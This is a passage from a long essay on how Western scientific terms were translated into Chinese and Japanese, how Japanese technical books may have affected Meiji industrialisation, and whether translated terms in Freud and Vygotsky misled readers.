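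Other translators had rival systems. Wilhelm Lobscheid, a German missionary, split the character *xing*, which traditionally referred to the five elements of Chinese philosophy, and put another character in the gap, such as "water" for hydrogen. The American W. A. P. Martin preferred two-character names such as "essence of carbon". Anatole Billequin, who taught chemistry in Beijing, objected to imitating sounds at all, because the pronunciation of a character varies between Chinese dialects. He named elements after their properties, so his character for cobalt combined "metal" with "blue", the colour of its salts.

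This caused confusion and some bad feeling. Tola mentions in *An Introduction to John Fryer's Theories on Translation into Chinese* that Martin's work used "diluting gas", Hobson's name for nitrogen, as the name for hydrogen. In 1869, Fryer began corresponding with another translator, John Kerr, about their differing versions of the same textbook, and according to Elman they were still at odds in 1895.

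Billequin's names were more informative than Fryer and Xu's, but devising them required knowledge of each element's history or chemistry. This was also hard to do for an element named after a planet, a place or a god. Anyone could apply Fryer and Xu's sound rule, even to elements not yet discovered. Fryer and Xu also used their names in many books on chemistry, mining, metallurgy and medicine, so readers met them constantly. In 1898 missionary societies tried to replace some of these names with more meaningful characters, but ten years later the Ministry of Education adopted nearly all of Fryer and Xu's in its chemical vocabulary.

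The names of the common gases took longer to settle. Rules published in 1933 wrote oxygen as 氧, which puts the radical for gas over the character for "sheep", chosen because it is pronounced *yang*. The new character kept the sound of Hobson's "nourishing" but not its meaning. The naming committee still combined a radical with a sound when it named four more elements in 2017. Organic chemists had also built names out of characters. *Building Molecules out of Characters* (Reynolds-Strange, 2023) interprets these names as both a response to the worldwide standardisation of scientific language and an expression of growing Chinese nationalism.

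### Fryer's glossary

Fryer wanted the same order in other sciences. In 1888 he published *The Translator's Vade-mecum*, a glossary of Chinese equivalents for English terms in chemistry, drugs, mineralogy and the steam engine. *Gabriele Tola, John Fryer and the translator's vade-mecum* (Meade, 2021) describes how Fryer edited terms that others had coined. For the mineral idocrase, he replaced the borrowing *yidukelasi* with a Chinese phrase meaning roughly "mixed-form stone". But he kept many terms he disliked because they were already in wide use, and he thought uniformity mattered more than accuracy.

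He set out his principles at a missionary conference in 1890. New terms should be short, come with a definition and, wherever possible, translate the meaning of the foreign word. Terms of the same class should resemble each other. For example, the Chinese terms for fractions, roots and multiples all ended in the character for "number", so he objected to a term for prime numbers that began with it. His main complaint was that almost every translator had "his own private set of terms" and kept it to himself.

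Not everyone shared his dislike of borrowing. Y. K. Yen, a Chinese clergyman, replied that people had quickly got used to *ai-ti-mei-tun*, "ultimatum", during China's recent war with France. Fryer also admitted that a good descriptive term could be awkward to form other terms from. *Huaxue* worked well for "chemistry", but "chemicals" then became "materials of the study of change".

Fryer predicted that neither his generation nor the next two would give China a final scientific vocabulary. Many of the terms in his own glossary did soon fall out of use. Tola's book on the glossary claims that it had wide influence, but Meade finds little evidence of this in later dictionaries.

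### Blood caves and the shortage of syllables

The success of the element names persuaded many people that new sciences needed new characters. In 1897 the reformer Liang Qichao proposed extending the method to everything, with the fish radical for new fish, the bird radical for new birds and so on. The China Medical Missionary Association went furthest. In 1901 its terminology committee decided to give each important bone a single character, and each part of the circulatory system a single character with the blood radical. An auricle of the heart became a "blood cave" and a ventricle a "blood spurter". Some of the characters were obsolete ones given new meanings, and others were new.

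They did not last. By 1937 the standard English-Chinese medical lexicon, which had once contained many of these characters, had dropped most of them in favour of Japanese compounds. Shen blames the sound of the new characters above all. Each Chinese character is one syllable, and the language has at most about 1,500 syllables that listeners can tell apart. The physician Yu Fengbin estimated in 1916 that Western medicine had more than 50,000 terms. If each were a single character, the average syllable would have to serve for

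50,000 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 33

medical terms, besides all the ordinary words with the same sound. With two syllables there are in principle 1,500 × 1,500, or 2.25 million, combinations. The committee's character for the uterus, for instance, was pronounced *gong*, just like the word for "palace". The compound *zigong*, literally "child palace", is longer but easy to recognise in a lecture.

Many readers could not work out how to pronounce the new characters. Calvin Mateer, a missionary who published a dictionary of technical terms in 1904, predicted that new characters would become more common. Nine years later his wife, Ada Mateer, wrote in her own book that "one is puzzled to know how to pronounce them".

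But some element names also sound alike. In Fryer and Xu's list, silicon, strontium and tin are all *xi*, ignoring tone. Chemists accepted this, presumably because there were only 64 names and a written symbol could make clear which element was meant. Shen's argument therefore shows that single characters could not supply a whole medical vocabulary, but it doesn't explain why any particular character failed.

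Shen's 2025 article adds that a radical shows a thing's class only on paper, while a compound can give the class its own syllable, which people can hear. Scholars of Dutch learning had been matching the parts of Dutch compounds with Chinese characters since at least 1810, and a Japanese medical vocabulary of 1873 has 163 terms ending in "inflammation", 143 ending in "medicine" and 107 ending in "disease". A student who knew the endings could tell at once what class an unfamiliar term belonged to, and a translator could coin new terms without consulting a committee. By 1921 Chinese physicists were advising colleagues to form terms from two or more existing characters and not to invent new characters.

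Translators in China already knew how to make compounds like these. Hobson's medical vocabulary of 1858 contained 45 terms that shared an ending meaning "inflammation". The mathematician Li Shanlan coined *xibao*, "cell", from two existing characters. The medical committee rejected it in favour of a single rare character, but Japanese writers used *xibao*, and it is now the standard word in both languages. The missionaries had wrongly generalised from chemistry, where new characters were practical because the list of names was short.

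### Terms from Japan

After China lost a war with Japan in 1895, many Chinese students went to Japan to study Western subjects. Japan was close, cheap and culturally familiar. The students translated Japanese textbooks. Because Japanese authors wrote most technical terms in Chinese characters, translators could copy them directly, which was easier than adopting terms from any other language.

Not all the Japanese terms won, as a few examples show.

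| Concept | Earlier term in China | Term in Japan | Usual Chinese term today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | *huaxue*, "study of change" | *seimi*, then *kagaku*, from Chinese | *huaxue* |
| Oxygen | *yangqi*, "nourishing gas" | *sanso*, "acid element" | *yangqi* |
| Artery | *mo*, a single character | *dōmyaku*, "moving vessel" | *dongmai*, from Japanese |
| Mineralogy | *jinshixue*, "study of metals and rocks" | *kinsekigaku*, then *kōbutsugaku* | *kuangwuxue*, from Japanese |
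| Definition | *jieshuo*, "explanation" | *teigi*, "fixed meaning" | *dingyi*, from Japanese |
| Evolution | *tianyan*, "heavenly evolution" | *shinka*, "advancing change" | *jinhua*, from Japanese |
| Logic | *mingxue*, "study of names" | *ronrigaku*, "study of reasoning" | *luoji*, borrowed by sound |

Mineralogy separates the qualities of the words from the circumstances better than medicine does, because both rival terms were ordinary compounds and easy to pronounce. The Arsenal's translators had used *jinshi*, "metals and rocks", for minerals around 1870. Japanese geologists at first used the same characters, then switched in the mid-1880s to *kōbutsu*, "ore things". The new word had some advantages, since a rock is usually a mixture of minerals, and "metals and rocks" was also the traditional name for the study of inscriptions on bronze and stone. But Chinese writers had used *jinshi*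 for decades despite these defects. *Kuangwu*, the Chinese reading of *kōbutsu*, became more common in the first decade of the twentieth century, when translations of Japanese textbooks and books by Chinese students in Japan introduced it.

Mathematics and botany followed a similar course. Li Shanlan and the missionary Alexander Wylie published a well-regarded translation on algebra and calculus in 1859, and Japanese readers learnt from Li's notation, but Elman reports that Japanese expressions displaced this Chinese work after 1900. In botany, Japanese terms overtook those that translators in China had introduced between 1858 and 1898. Elman attributes the change to the fact that, after 1895, Japan was seen as the best available source of Western science. The war also affected how people judged the Chinese language. Fryer had argued for years that Chinese was suitable for science, but in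 May 1895, while seeking a professorship in California, he predicted its "gradual decay" and said that English would become China's learned language.

Prestige cannot explain everything, because Chinese adopted only some of the terms in the chemistry textbooks that the same students brought back. It took the Japanese terms for "element", "atom", "molecule", "organic" and "inorganic". Some translators also copied *sanso* and *suiso* for oxygen and hydrogen, using the Chinese readings *suansu* and *shuisu*, but these never displaced Fryer and Xu's names, which had by then been used in books for thirty years. Japanese also lacked a complete set of replacements that Chinese could copy. Japanese authors increasingly wrote the names of metals not in characters but in katakana, a phonetic script that most Chinese readers could not read.

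Established use alone was not enough to protect a Chinese term, as Li's mathematics shows. Chinese terms seem to have been safest where they were already widely used and Japanese textbooks did not supply a full set that translators could copy. Where Japanese textbooks did supply one, translators usually adopted it for its convenience and prestige, even when the Chinese words were adequate. The government-sponsored dictionaries described earlier may have contributed to Japan's advantage in books and teachers.

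### Yan Fu's lost words

Yan Fu (1853–1921), the most famous Chinese translator of his day, firmly opposed the Japanese terms. His version of *Evolution and Ethics*, by the British biologist T. H. Huxley, appeared in 1898 as *Tianyanlun*, "On Heavenly Evolution". It went through more than thirty editions in a decade, according to China Daily's *The master of translation* (2024). Despite the book's popularity, its term for evolution, *tianyan*, did not prevail.

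Yan held that a scientific term must have exactly one meaning and that Chinese scholars had a habit of explaining one word by another instead of defining it. He also distrusted radicals, because the one in the character for "whale" classes it as a fish. He compared lecturing on science in Chinese to repairing watches with saws and hammers. He thought ordinary words were too loose for science, so he often chose rare and archaic ones. *Investigating Western social science terminology*, a 2025 statistical study of his vocabulary, finds that he preferred domestication, which means fitting foreign concepts to Chinese tradition.

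For logic he used *mingxue*, "the study of names", which recalled ancient Chinese debates about names and reality. The allusion was familiar to educated readers, but it suggested a science of words more than one of inference. The Japanese term, "study of reasoning", was closer to the modern subject. Chinese eventually adopted *luoji* as its usual word instead of either term. *Luoji* imitates the English sound, an approach that would have disappointed Fryer. In 1919 the writer Zhu Ziqing recorded a proposal to add the "heart" radical to both characters, but people learned the word without it.

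*The War of Neologisms* lists officials, scholars and students who sided with Yan and harshly criticised the Japanese imports, among them the powerful official Zhang Zhidong. Yan was also in charge of reviewing scientific terms for the Ministry of Education in 1909–1910. Most of the Japanese terms had still entered Chinese by the 1920s.

Yan's choice of words was partly to blame. *Jinhua* can serve as a verb, so a biologist can say that a species evolves, whereas *tianyan* already contains the word for heaven, which makes it awkward to apply to a species. Archaic terms were also harder for students than for the old scholars who had written them. But Yan's terms came from a small number of his own translations, while Japanese textbooks covered whole subjects with a consistent vocabulary. A student who had learnt a dozen Japanese terms in class had little reason to replace one of them with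 Yan's.

### Did *jinhua* turn evolution into progress?

In Darwin's theory, natural selection favours whatever helps an organism survive and reproduce where it lives, so a parasite that loses its eyes has evolved as much as a bird that gains better ones. The first character of *jinhua* means "to advance", which may suggest that evolution means improvement, but the word isn't necessarily the source of that belief.

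Chinese readers, however, could still find the idea of progress in *Tianyanlun*, even though it did not use *jinhua* as its name for evolution. Huxley's essay allowed for evolution from complex forms back to simpler ones, but Yan supplemented it with the ideas of the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who saw evolution as a general movement towards greater organisation. In a note that Shen translates, Yan describes things as changing "from simplicity to complexity" and from chaos to order. Yan wanted to warn China of its danger, and a theory in which nations could advance or perish suited that purpose. Qi's *Yan Fu's Unfaithful Translation of Thomas Huxley's Evolution and Ethics* likewise attributes Yan's departures from the original mainly to his political aims. On Qi's reading, "heavenly" was meant to make the theory more acceptable and easier to understand, not to suggest improvement.

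Readers also had little else on evolution to compare with Yan's account. Elman holds that Protestant missionaries, who had translated much other science, delayed the arrival of modern biology in China by three decades because they objected to Darwin. Truchon, in a French study of how evolutionary theory reached China, dates Yan's first sketch of Darwin's biology to 1895, 36 years after *On the Origin of Species*. By the time *jinhua* became the normal term, Yan's readers already knew evolution as a lesson about national survival.

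*Jinhua* may have made that reading harder to abandon, since every use of the word repeats the idea of advance. Analysing its characters isn't enough to prove this without evidence of how readers understood the word, because Spencer reached much the same view in English using "evolution", whose Latin root means only "to unroll".

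## Does technical vocabulary in the local language speed adoption?

By the 1920s Chinese and Japanese shared much of their technical vocabulary, but Japan had industrialised decades earlier. Between 1883 and 1896, manufactured goods rose from about a fifth of Japan's exports to around 60%, a bigger shift than Juhász and colleagues found anywhere else. They attribute this to Japanese entrepreneurs being able by then to read, in Japanese, how to run a modern factory. Their study is the most ambitious attempt to measure how technical knowledge in the local language affects an economy. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024), called it "truly compelling". However, it provides much more evidence about the effect of having technical books in the local language than about the effect of the vocabulary itself.

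### The government dictionaries

Soon after American warships arrived in 1853, the Japanese government set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to compile English-Japanese dictionaries. The dictionaries were meant to get translators to use the same terms. Translators had little reason to give up their own words and no easy way to find out what others had chosen.

It was also hard to profit from this work, because anyone could copy a new word for free and translators could not stop a rival from paraphrasing a finished book and selling it. Juhász and colleagues conclude that private publishers would have produced too few dictionaries and translations.

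The institute printed only 200 copies of its first dictionary in 1862, but a much larger reprint followed in 1866. Its second dictionary, published in 1871, had two to three times as many words, including many technical terms. The economists counted new words by year, using a historical dictionary of 300,000 Japanese words that gives the earliest known document for each. About 100 new words appeared in a typical year before the 1860s, about 500 after the first dictionary, and more than 1,000 after the second. The count had barely changed after the Americans showed the Japanese a working locomotive and a telegraph in 1854, so seeing the machines was evidently not enough to make people start naming them.

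However, the count includes words of every kind, and it depends on which documents survive. A country that prints more will leave more first uses, and a dictionary can itself be the first document to contain a word. In the comments on Language Log's *The transformative power of translation*, the linguist John Whitman pointed out that the economists' graph shows nearly 500 new words in 1837, a total that Japan did not match until 1868. The government had run a translation office since 1811. Udagawa Yōan's chemistry book also began to appear in 1837, so one author may account for part of that spike. The historian Peter Kornicki added that Japanese scholars had been creating scientific words since the eighteenth century and were used to learning from translations.

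The dictionaries did not settle every term. Newspapers still spelled the word for "telephone" in two ways in the 1880s, and Yōan's names for hydrogen and carbon had been in print for decades before 1862. Evidently, a popular textbook could spread a term too. The economists did not check whether translators used the dictionaries' words, which would be a direct test of the coordination argument.

### Counting technical books

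Juhász and colleagues also searched library catalogues for books in 33 languages on technology, industry, applied science, commerce and agriculture. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic.

Japanese started from a similarly low level. Translators had put only 8 Western technical books into Japanese by 1860, but 608 by 1900. The total stock of technical books, including original works, went from doubling every 44 years to doubling every eight. Japan's National Diet Library has 706 such books from up to 1880 and 2,823 from up to 1890. Only English and French had more than that in 1870.

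The economists left out medicine and the pure sciences, so their count would exclude Yōan's chemistry and Fryer's chemistry textbook in China. They also had to use different kinds of catalogue for different languages. For Arabic, they found no national library they could search, so they relied on WorldCat, a joint catalogue of thousands of libraries. The figure of 71 is therefore rough, but the search is unlikely to have missed thousands of Arabic engineering manuals.

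Large cotton mills in Osaka and elsewhere ran schools for their male workers, with textbooks that were mainly translations of catalogues and instructions from Platt Brothers, a British maker of spinning machines. An 1873 translation explained how to set up an American knitting machine at home.

It is less clear how much of this was the government's doing. Government employees made up 74% of the people the economists could identify as translators of technical books between 1870 and 1885, but officials could also translate books on their own account. Ruselle Meade, a historian of Japanese science, found in *Translating Technology in Japan's Meiji Enlightenment, 1870–1879* that the government often led the effort but that many translators used cheap printing to publish their own work. Cotsen Children's Library's *Of Madness, Murder, and Measles* describes a public "mania for sideways writing",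 meaning Western languages, which authors rushed to satisfy.

Original technical works in Japanese soon outnumbered translations, according to *Making Knowledge Move* (Meade, 2013). Most Japanese readers never opened a technical manual and instead learned about science from popular books. *Science across the Meiji divide* (Meade, 2023) argues that historians have neglected these books because they regarded the genre as premodern.

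### Which industries had something to learn?

Books and factories could have multiplied in the same decades by coincidence, so Juhász and colleagues compared individual industries. If the books mattered, the industries with the most to learn from British technology should have grown fastest once the books existed.

To measure how much each industry had to learn, they collected 460 English-language manuals, mostly from the mid-nineteenth century, and sorted them by industry. They then compared the manuals' vocabulary with that of short summaries of British patents issued between 1780 and 1852. They counted single words and pairs such as "steam engine", and gave more weight to those that appeared in few books. They discarded the 1,000 most common words in the Bible, which they did not consider jargon. They also discarded words from the industries' own names, because a book about growing cotton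 might otherwise have looked like one about spinning it.

The result is a score called British Patent Relevance. If *P* is the list of word weights for the patents and *M* the list for an industry's manuals, then

relevance = (*P* · *M*) / (|*P*| |*M*|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the two weights for each word and adds the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the lists, so a long manual does not score higher merely for being long. Suppose the only words were "spindle" and "hearth", with weights of 12 and 5 in the patents. The length of the patent list is √(12² + 5²) = 13. A yarn manual that used only "spindle" would score 12/13, or about 0.92, and a charcoal manual that used only "hearth" would score 5/13, or about 0.38. With thousands of words, the real scores are much lower, ranging from 0.146 for textile yarn down to 0.007 for lead.

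The economists deliberately left Japanese text out of the score. Translators may have favoured industries that were already promising, in which case a count of Japanese books would have confused cause and effect. But this also means that an industry's score does not depend on whether its machines had clear Japanese names or opaque borrowed ones.

### Exports in 37 regions

The economists assembled trade figures for 93 industries in 37 regions, some of them countries and some groups of colonies. For each region *i* and industry *k*, they estimated

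export growth*ᵢₖ* = *aᵢ* + *bᵢ* × relevance*ₖ* + error*ᵢₖ*.

The term *aᵢ* accounts for anything that raised or lowered all of a region's exports equally, such as a change in the exchange rate. The number of interest, *b*, shows whether industries with more to learn from British patents grew faster than the region's other industries.

In Japan, between the early 1880s and about 1910, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in an industry one standard deviation higher in relevance (a typical gap between industries). In the other regions taken together, such an industry's exports grew 3 points a year more slowly.

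Regions where people spoke English, French, German or Italian had plenty of technical books, so they should have resembled Japan. Their estimate was 7.8 points higher than that of the remaining regions outside Japan, but the estimate for those remaining regions was −7.0, which puts the book-rich regions at only about +0.8. Juhász and colleagues reply that Japan, as a latecomer, had more to learn. That is reasonable, but it leaves Japan as the only place with a large positive effect.

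The trade data are also more limited than the number of regions suggests, because they come from the customs records of Belgium, Italy, Japan and the United States. For India, for example, they include only sales to those four countries and omit sales to Britain.

The 12-point figure also deserves some suspicion. Adding 12 points a year to flat exports would multiply them by 17 over 25 years. The study's *Online Appendix* also reports estimates that measure Japanese growth from 1875, with fewer industries. For periods ending in 1895 or later, these are between 1.4 and 2.8 points a year. A few collapsing industries may explain the gap. In the sample behind the larger figure, the median Japanese industry grew by 4% a year, but average growth was −5%, so some industries must have shrunk drastically.

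Juhász and colleagues also report that productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster in a Japanese industry with one standard deviation more relevance. They inferred this from exports, not factory measurements, using a trade model in which a 1% gain in productivity raises exports by about 8.28%. Dividing the export result of 12.1 by 8.28 gives roughly 1.5, so most of the productivity result follows from the export result and the model, and it is not independent evidence.

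The export result holds under many changes to the calculation. The estimate is between 11 and 12 points using later British patents or American ones, 11 without textiles, 12 for manufacturing alone, and 11 without exports to Asia, which were Japan's main trade in manufactures. Adjusting for each industry's use of steam power makes no real difference. It seems safe to conclude that Japanese industries close to British technology did unusually well, but not that books were the reason.

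### The turn in the 1880s

The economists' best argument for books is timing. Japan opened to trade in 1858, and the new government carried out most of its major reforms between 1868 and 1875. If either had been enough, they argue, the industries closest to British technology should have pulled ahead sooner. They repeated the calculation for Japan alone, from 1875 to successive end years. The last column below is each rate multiplied by the number of years, which ignores compounding but shows roughly how far ahead or behind these industries were.

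| Period | Difference in annual export growth (points) | Rough total by the end (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1875–1880 | −10.4 | −52 |
| 1875–1885 | −2.7 | −27 |
| 1875–1890 | +1.1 | +17 |
| 1875–1895 | +2.8 | +56 |
| 1875–1900 | +2.2 | +55 |
| 1875–1905 | +2.0 | +60 |
| 1875–1910 | +1.4 | +49 |

In the late 1870s, the industries closest to British technology were falling behind in Japan, as they were in other poor regions. The estimate for these industries turns positive in 1890 and becomes statistically significant in 1895 (at the 1% level according to the main text, but at 5% in the appendix). Juhász and colleagues therefore date the reversal to around 1890, by which time Japan had technical books in Japanese.

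But every period in the table includes the bad years after 1875, so the average is slow to show a recovery. The last column suggests that the industries closest to British technology were already catching up between 1880 and 1885. The comparison is rough, because the number of industries varies between 40 and 47. If it is right, the recovery began when Japan had only a fraction of the technical books it would have by 1890. Books may still have helped, since their number quadrupled in the 1880s, but the timing is weaker evidence of this than the graph of averages suggests.

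### Schools, engineers and taxes

Early reforms could also have taken years to show effects. Compulsory schooling began in 1872, and a child who started at six that year was seventeen in 1883, just as manufactured exports took off. About 40% of eligible boys attended school in 1874, 58% by 1879, and more than 90% before the end of the century. The national curriculum gave at least 40% of class time to scientific subjects, more than in any other country at the time.

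Comparing industries within Japan removes the effect of improvements that helped all of them equally, but not of those that helped some more than others. Technical education probably helped spinning mills more than spice growers. The economists cite Serguey Braguinsky's study of Japanese cotton mills in the 1890s, in which mills with at least one college-educated engineer mixed their cotton differently, had many more spindles and were more productive and profitable. Those engineers had read technical manuals, but they had also spent years learning to run machines.

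The government also hired 2,400 foreigners as teachers and advisers. One purchasing agent said Japan should import not only "a dead machine" but a "live machine", meaning an instructor. Some skills, such as the hand movements of a master spinner, are hard to write down, and workers had to learn them by watching.

A land tax introduced in 1873 helped to pay for all this, and by 1884 Japan was collecting about eight times as much tax per person as China. Juhász and colleagues treat schools and foreign instructors as necessary for the books to be useful, since people had to be able to read and understand the manuals. This is reasonable, but it makes the separate effect of the books very hard to measure. The effect of their vocabulary is even harder to measure, because the study has no vocabulary variable that differs between industries.

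Researchers could build such a measure by recording when each industry's main terms became standard in Japanese and whether they were compounds, borrowings or foreign spellings. If, among industries with the same number of books, those whose terms settled earlier grew faster, that would be evidence that vocabulary itself affects adoption.

### Learning engineering in English

Japan's leading engineers did not begin with Japanese terms. The Imperial College of Engineering, founded in 1871 under a young Scot, Henry Dyer, taught in English. Its library held 340 copies of one English geometry textbook and 55 each of two engineering manuals by Dyer's own professor, W. J. M. Rankine. Other advanced schools with foreign teachers worked in a similar way. Under rules of 1873, MEXT's *Higher Education in the Early Meiji Era* records, applicants needed two years at a foreign-language school before they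 could enter. (MEXT is Japan's education ministry.)

The arrangement was expensive and reached few people. Meade describes a separate technical literature in Japanese that developed for everyone outside the elite college. As Japanese teachers replaced foreign ones after 1880, publishers issued new translations of some of the same manuals, including an American guide to land surveying that had first appeared in Japanese in 1873. In 1883 the university in Tokyo announced that it would teach entirely in Japanese from 1886.

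A country can acquire a technology through a small group trained in a foreign language. This may be the quickest way to start, since the students can use existing textbooks without waiting for agreement on local terms. This approach becomes difficult when thousands of foremen, mechanics and mill managers need the same knowledge.

India under British rule is an example of what can happen without that second stage. After 1835, higher and technical education was in English, and in 1910 there were virtually no technical books in Hindi, Urdu or Tamil. The 1891 census counted 386,032 Indians who could read English, or 0.14% of the population. Juhász and colleagues estimate that about 16 million Japanese could read a manual in Japanese, more than forty for every Indian who could read one in English. They quote S. D. Mehta's history of India's cotton mills, which says English engineers had trouble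 making themselves understood by the workers and often by the mill owners too.

This comparison probably exaggerates the role of language. The Japanese figure assumes that 40% of the population was literate and that all of them could follow a technical manual. The comparison is also between all Japanese readers and only those Indians who read English. Hindi manuals would have helped only Indians who could read Hindi, and the economists do not say how many there were. A visitor to Asian cotton mills in 1930 was impressed that every Japanese mill girl could read and write, which was a result of schooling more than of technical vocabulary.

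Universities may stop teaching in the local language even when it has a full set of technical terms. The University of Tokyo's graduate school of engineering announced in 2025 that it would teach all classes in English "as a general rule" from 2026. The Japan Times' *More Japanese universities pushing English classes* (2025) reports objections that students who have studied almost entirely in Japanese will struggle, and that many lecturers may not be ready. Asia News Network's *More Japanese universities offering classes taught in English to attract international students* quotes similar fears about earlier courses. The universities want foreign students and a better international standing, and nobody is complaining that Japanese lacks the technical terms.

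### Words without books, and books without words

China and Korea come closer to separating the effect of vocabulary from the effect of texts, because both took over Japan's terms. Ross King, a specialist in Korean, wrote on Language Log that Korean adopted them "lock, stock, and barrel" within about a generation, changing only the pronunciation. Both languages thus gained a modern technical vocabulary with little effort, yet Juhász and colleagues counted about 70,000 technical books in Japanese in 1950, about 1,000 in Chinese and fewer than 100 in Korean.

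Ready-made words were clearly not enough to produce books. Books were scarce in China because it had been through invasion and civil war. Korea had been a Japanese colony until 1945, so educated Koreans could often use Japanese books and had less need for Korean ones.

Technical books did not guarantee growth either. After 1949 the Chinese government organised large-scale translation, mainly from Russian, and by the early 1960s there were over 30,000 technical books in Chinese. Yet incomes in 1961 were barely higher than in 1950, and growth did not pick up until after 1976. The economists blame Mao's policies for the slow growth and conclude that technical books are necessary for industrialisation but not sufficient. China's experience fits that conclusion but cannot show that books were necessary. Testing that would mean looking for countries that industrialised without them, and few countries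 were industrial in the nineteenth century.

The opposite combination is a local-language book filled with foreign terms. Juhász and colleagues believe this would not have worked in Japan, because a manual that spelled out all its jargon by sound would have been "transliteration, not translation". No Japanese industry tried it on a large scale, so their data cannot test this. The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh adopted a version of the approach in 2022, when it introduced Hindi textbooks for first-year medical students that kept many English terms but spelled them in the Hindi script. Students read explanations in their own language, while the terms still match those in English-language journals. Syrian medical schools, by contrast, have long taught in Arabic with largely Arabic terms.

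Exam results from Hindi and English classes are not enough to judge the Indian approach, because students who choose Hindi tend to come from different schools. A fairer test would give similar students the same Hindi explanation, using Hindi terms for half of them and English terms for the rest, and compare how much each group understood and remembered. The Meiji record is good evidence that people need technical texts they can read, but it does not show how much it matters whether those texts use a Japanese term for the telegraph (*denshin*) or a borrowed one (*teregarafu*).

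## When has a translated term misled its users?

Terms made from familiar words are easier to misunderstand than opaque borrowings such as *teregarafu*. Scholars have often blamed particular translations for misleading readers. Three of the best-known disputes are about the English translations of Sigmund Freud, those of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, and the English and Chinese names for Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

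### How to tell whether a word is to blame

A bad term can coexist with a common misunderstanding without causing it. People learn chemistry and trigonometry even though oxygen and the sine have mistaken names.

Three findings together would make a convincing case that a translated term misled its users. First, people who read the original make the mistake less often. If they don't, the idea may be difficult, or its author may have explained it badly. Second, the mistake follows from the everyday meaning of the word the translator chose. Third, the mistake becomes rarer once people start using a different word.

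Few cases are likely to pass the whole test, if only because people seldom replace an established term. A term that fails may still have contributed to a misunderstanding by reinforcing a mistake that readers would have made anyway, as *jinhua* may have done for evolution. But a critic without any of this evidence has shown only that the translation is poor.

### Freud's "I" and the Latin ego

Freud took much of his vocabulary from ordinary German. He called two parts of the mind *das Ich*, "the I", and *das Es*, "the It". For the attachment of mental energy to a person or an idea, he used *Besetzung*, which can also mean the occupation of a town or the filling of a post. James Strachey and his fellow translators, whose *Standard Edition* began to appear in the 1950s, preferred Latin and Greek. They translated *das Ich* and *das Es* as "the ego" and "the id", and *Besetzung* as "cathexis".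 King, in *Lost in Translation*, also cites *Fehlleistung*, literally "faulty achievement", Freud's word for slips of the tongue and similar blunders, which became "parapraxis" in English.

King was reviewing *Freud and Man's Soul* (1982) by Bruno Bettelheim, a Viennese-born psychologist who had run a school for disturbed children in Chicago. Bettelheim accused Freud's translators of making a humane writer sound clinical. According to the summary in Kirkus Reviews, he complained that they had turned plain words into jargon, often deleted Freud's references to the soul, and made his modest titles sound dogmatic. Bettelheim had noticed that his American students tended to intellectualise psychoanalysis instead of applying it to themselves.

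Freud's most famous sentence about the aim of therapy, *Wo Es war, soll Ich werden*, is usually translated as "Where id was, there ego shall be", but "Where it was, I shall come to be" would be closer. The German describes a person taking possession of something that had felt alien, while the usual English version seems to describe one part of the mind taking over another. The psychologist James Hillman read the sentence as describing a kind of colonisation. But Freud himself went on to compare the process to draining the Zuiderzee, a Dutch inland sea, so the idea of gaining territory did not come only from the Latin words "id" and "ego".

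Bettelheim's students may have behaved as they did for other reasons. American analysts wanted the medical profession to accept them, which would have encouraged a clinical reading of any translation, and Freud had often insisted that his work was a science. French translators used the ordinary word *le moi* for the ego, yet French psychoanalysis is not known for being less intellectual.

"Cathexis" has no everyday meaning in English, so it can't have misled anyone through one. Its drawback is that English readers have to look it up and will miss the associations of *Besetzung*. "Ego" is a better candidate because in everyday English it means self-importance, which *Ich* does not. A reader could therefore mistake Freud's ego for a person's vanity. Bettelheim's complaint, however, was that "ego" sounded cold and impersonal.

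Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist and psychoanalyst who spent years revising the *Standard Edition*, rejects most of this criticism. According to a lecture summary from the American Psychoanalytic Association, he argues that German and English scientists follow different conventions, so a plain word in a German treatise may correspond to a Latin one in English. He also argues that Freud was personally involved in Strachey's choices, and that critics overlook how much Freud's psychology continued his earlier writing on the nervous system. King thought some of the losses were inevitable in any translation. The philosopher Arnold Davidson, in the London Review of Books' *On the Englishing of Freud*, doubted that criticising translations was the best way to settle whether Freud was a scientist or a humanist.

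Solms does accept one of the most common objections, which is to Strachey's translation of *Trieb* as "instinct". German has a separate word for instinct, *Instinkt*, and Solms told InsideHook, in *Reading Sigmund Freud in 2024 Can Benefit Your Mental Health*, that Strachey's choice was an error and that *Trieb* means "drive". An instinct, such as nest-building in birds, is a fixed pattern of behaviour, while a Freudian drive is an inner pressure that people can satisfy in many ways. An English reader could easily conclude from "instinct" that Freud thought human desires were fixed too.

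But people who read Freud in German also found him too biological. By the 1920s, German-speaking sociologists and psychoanalysts were criticising his emphasis on sexual energy as "biologism", although the word they read was *Trieb*. "Instinct" may have strengthened this impression in English, but it did not create it.

Solms's *Revised Standard Edition of the Complete Psychological Works of Sigmund Freud* (2024) keeps Strachey's translations and adds notes to clarify and update them (Fancher, 2025). Solms changed "instinct" to "drive" but kept "ego" and "id". He also translated 56 essays and letters that the old edition had left out, using the standard technical vocabulary. According to a description by the bookseller Kona Stories, subtle underlining marks his revisions, so readers can see where "drive" has replaced "instinct". It is too early to tell whether readers now understand Freud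 differently.

"Instinct" was therefore a real mistranslation, and the misreading people blame on it matches the word's ordinary meaning. But there is no good evidence that German readers avoided that misreading, or that switching to "drive" has corrected it. The case against "ego" and "cathexis" is even weaker and rests mostly on Bettelheim's dislike of the terms.

### Teaching, learning and *obuchenie*

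The Russian word *obuchenie* covers both a teacher organising what a child does and the child learning from it. *Mind in Society*, the 1978 collection through which many English speakers know Vygotsky, translated it as "learning". Cole, one of the book's editors, regrets this. In *The Perils of Translation* (2009), he writes that he was the only editor who read Russian and takes responsibility for the misunderstandings. English versions of Vygotsky's *Thinking and Speech* use "instruction" for the same word.

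The choice matters because the essay is about how *obuchenie* affects a child's development. Vygotsky thought good teaching could set off development that would not otherwise happen. He rejected the view, which he attributed to Jean Piaget, that children's minds develop on their own and teachers must wait until the children are ready. He also rejected the view of William James and Edward Thorndike that development is just an accumulation of habits, so that every bit of learning is an equal bit of development.

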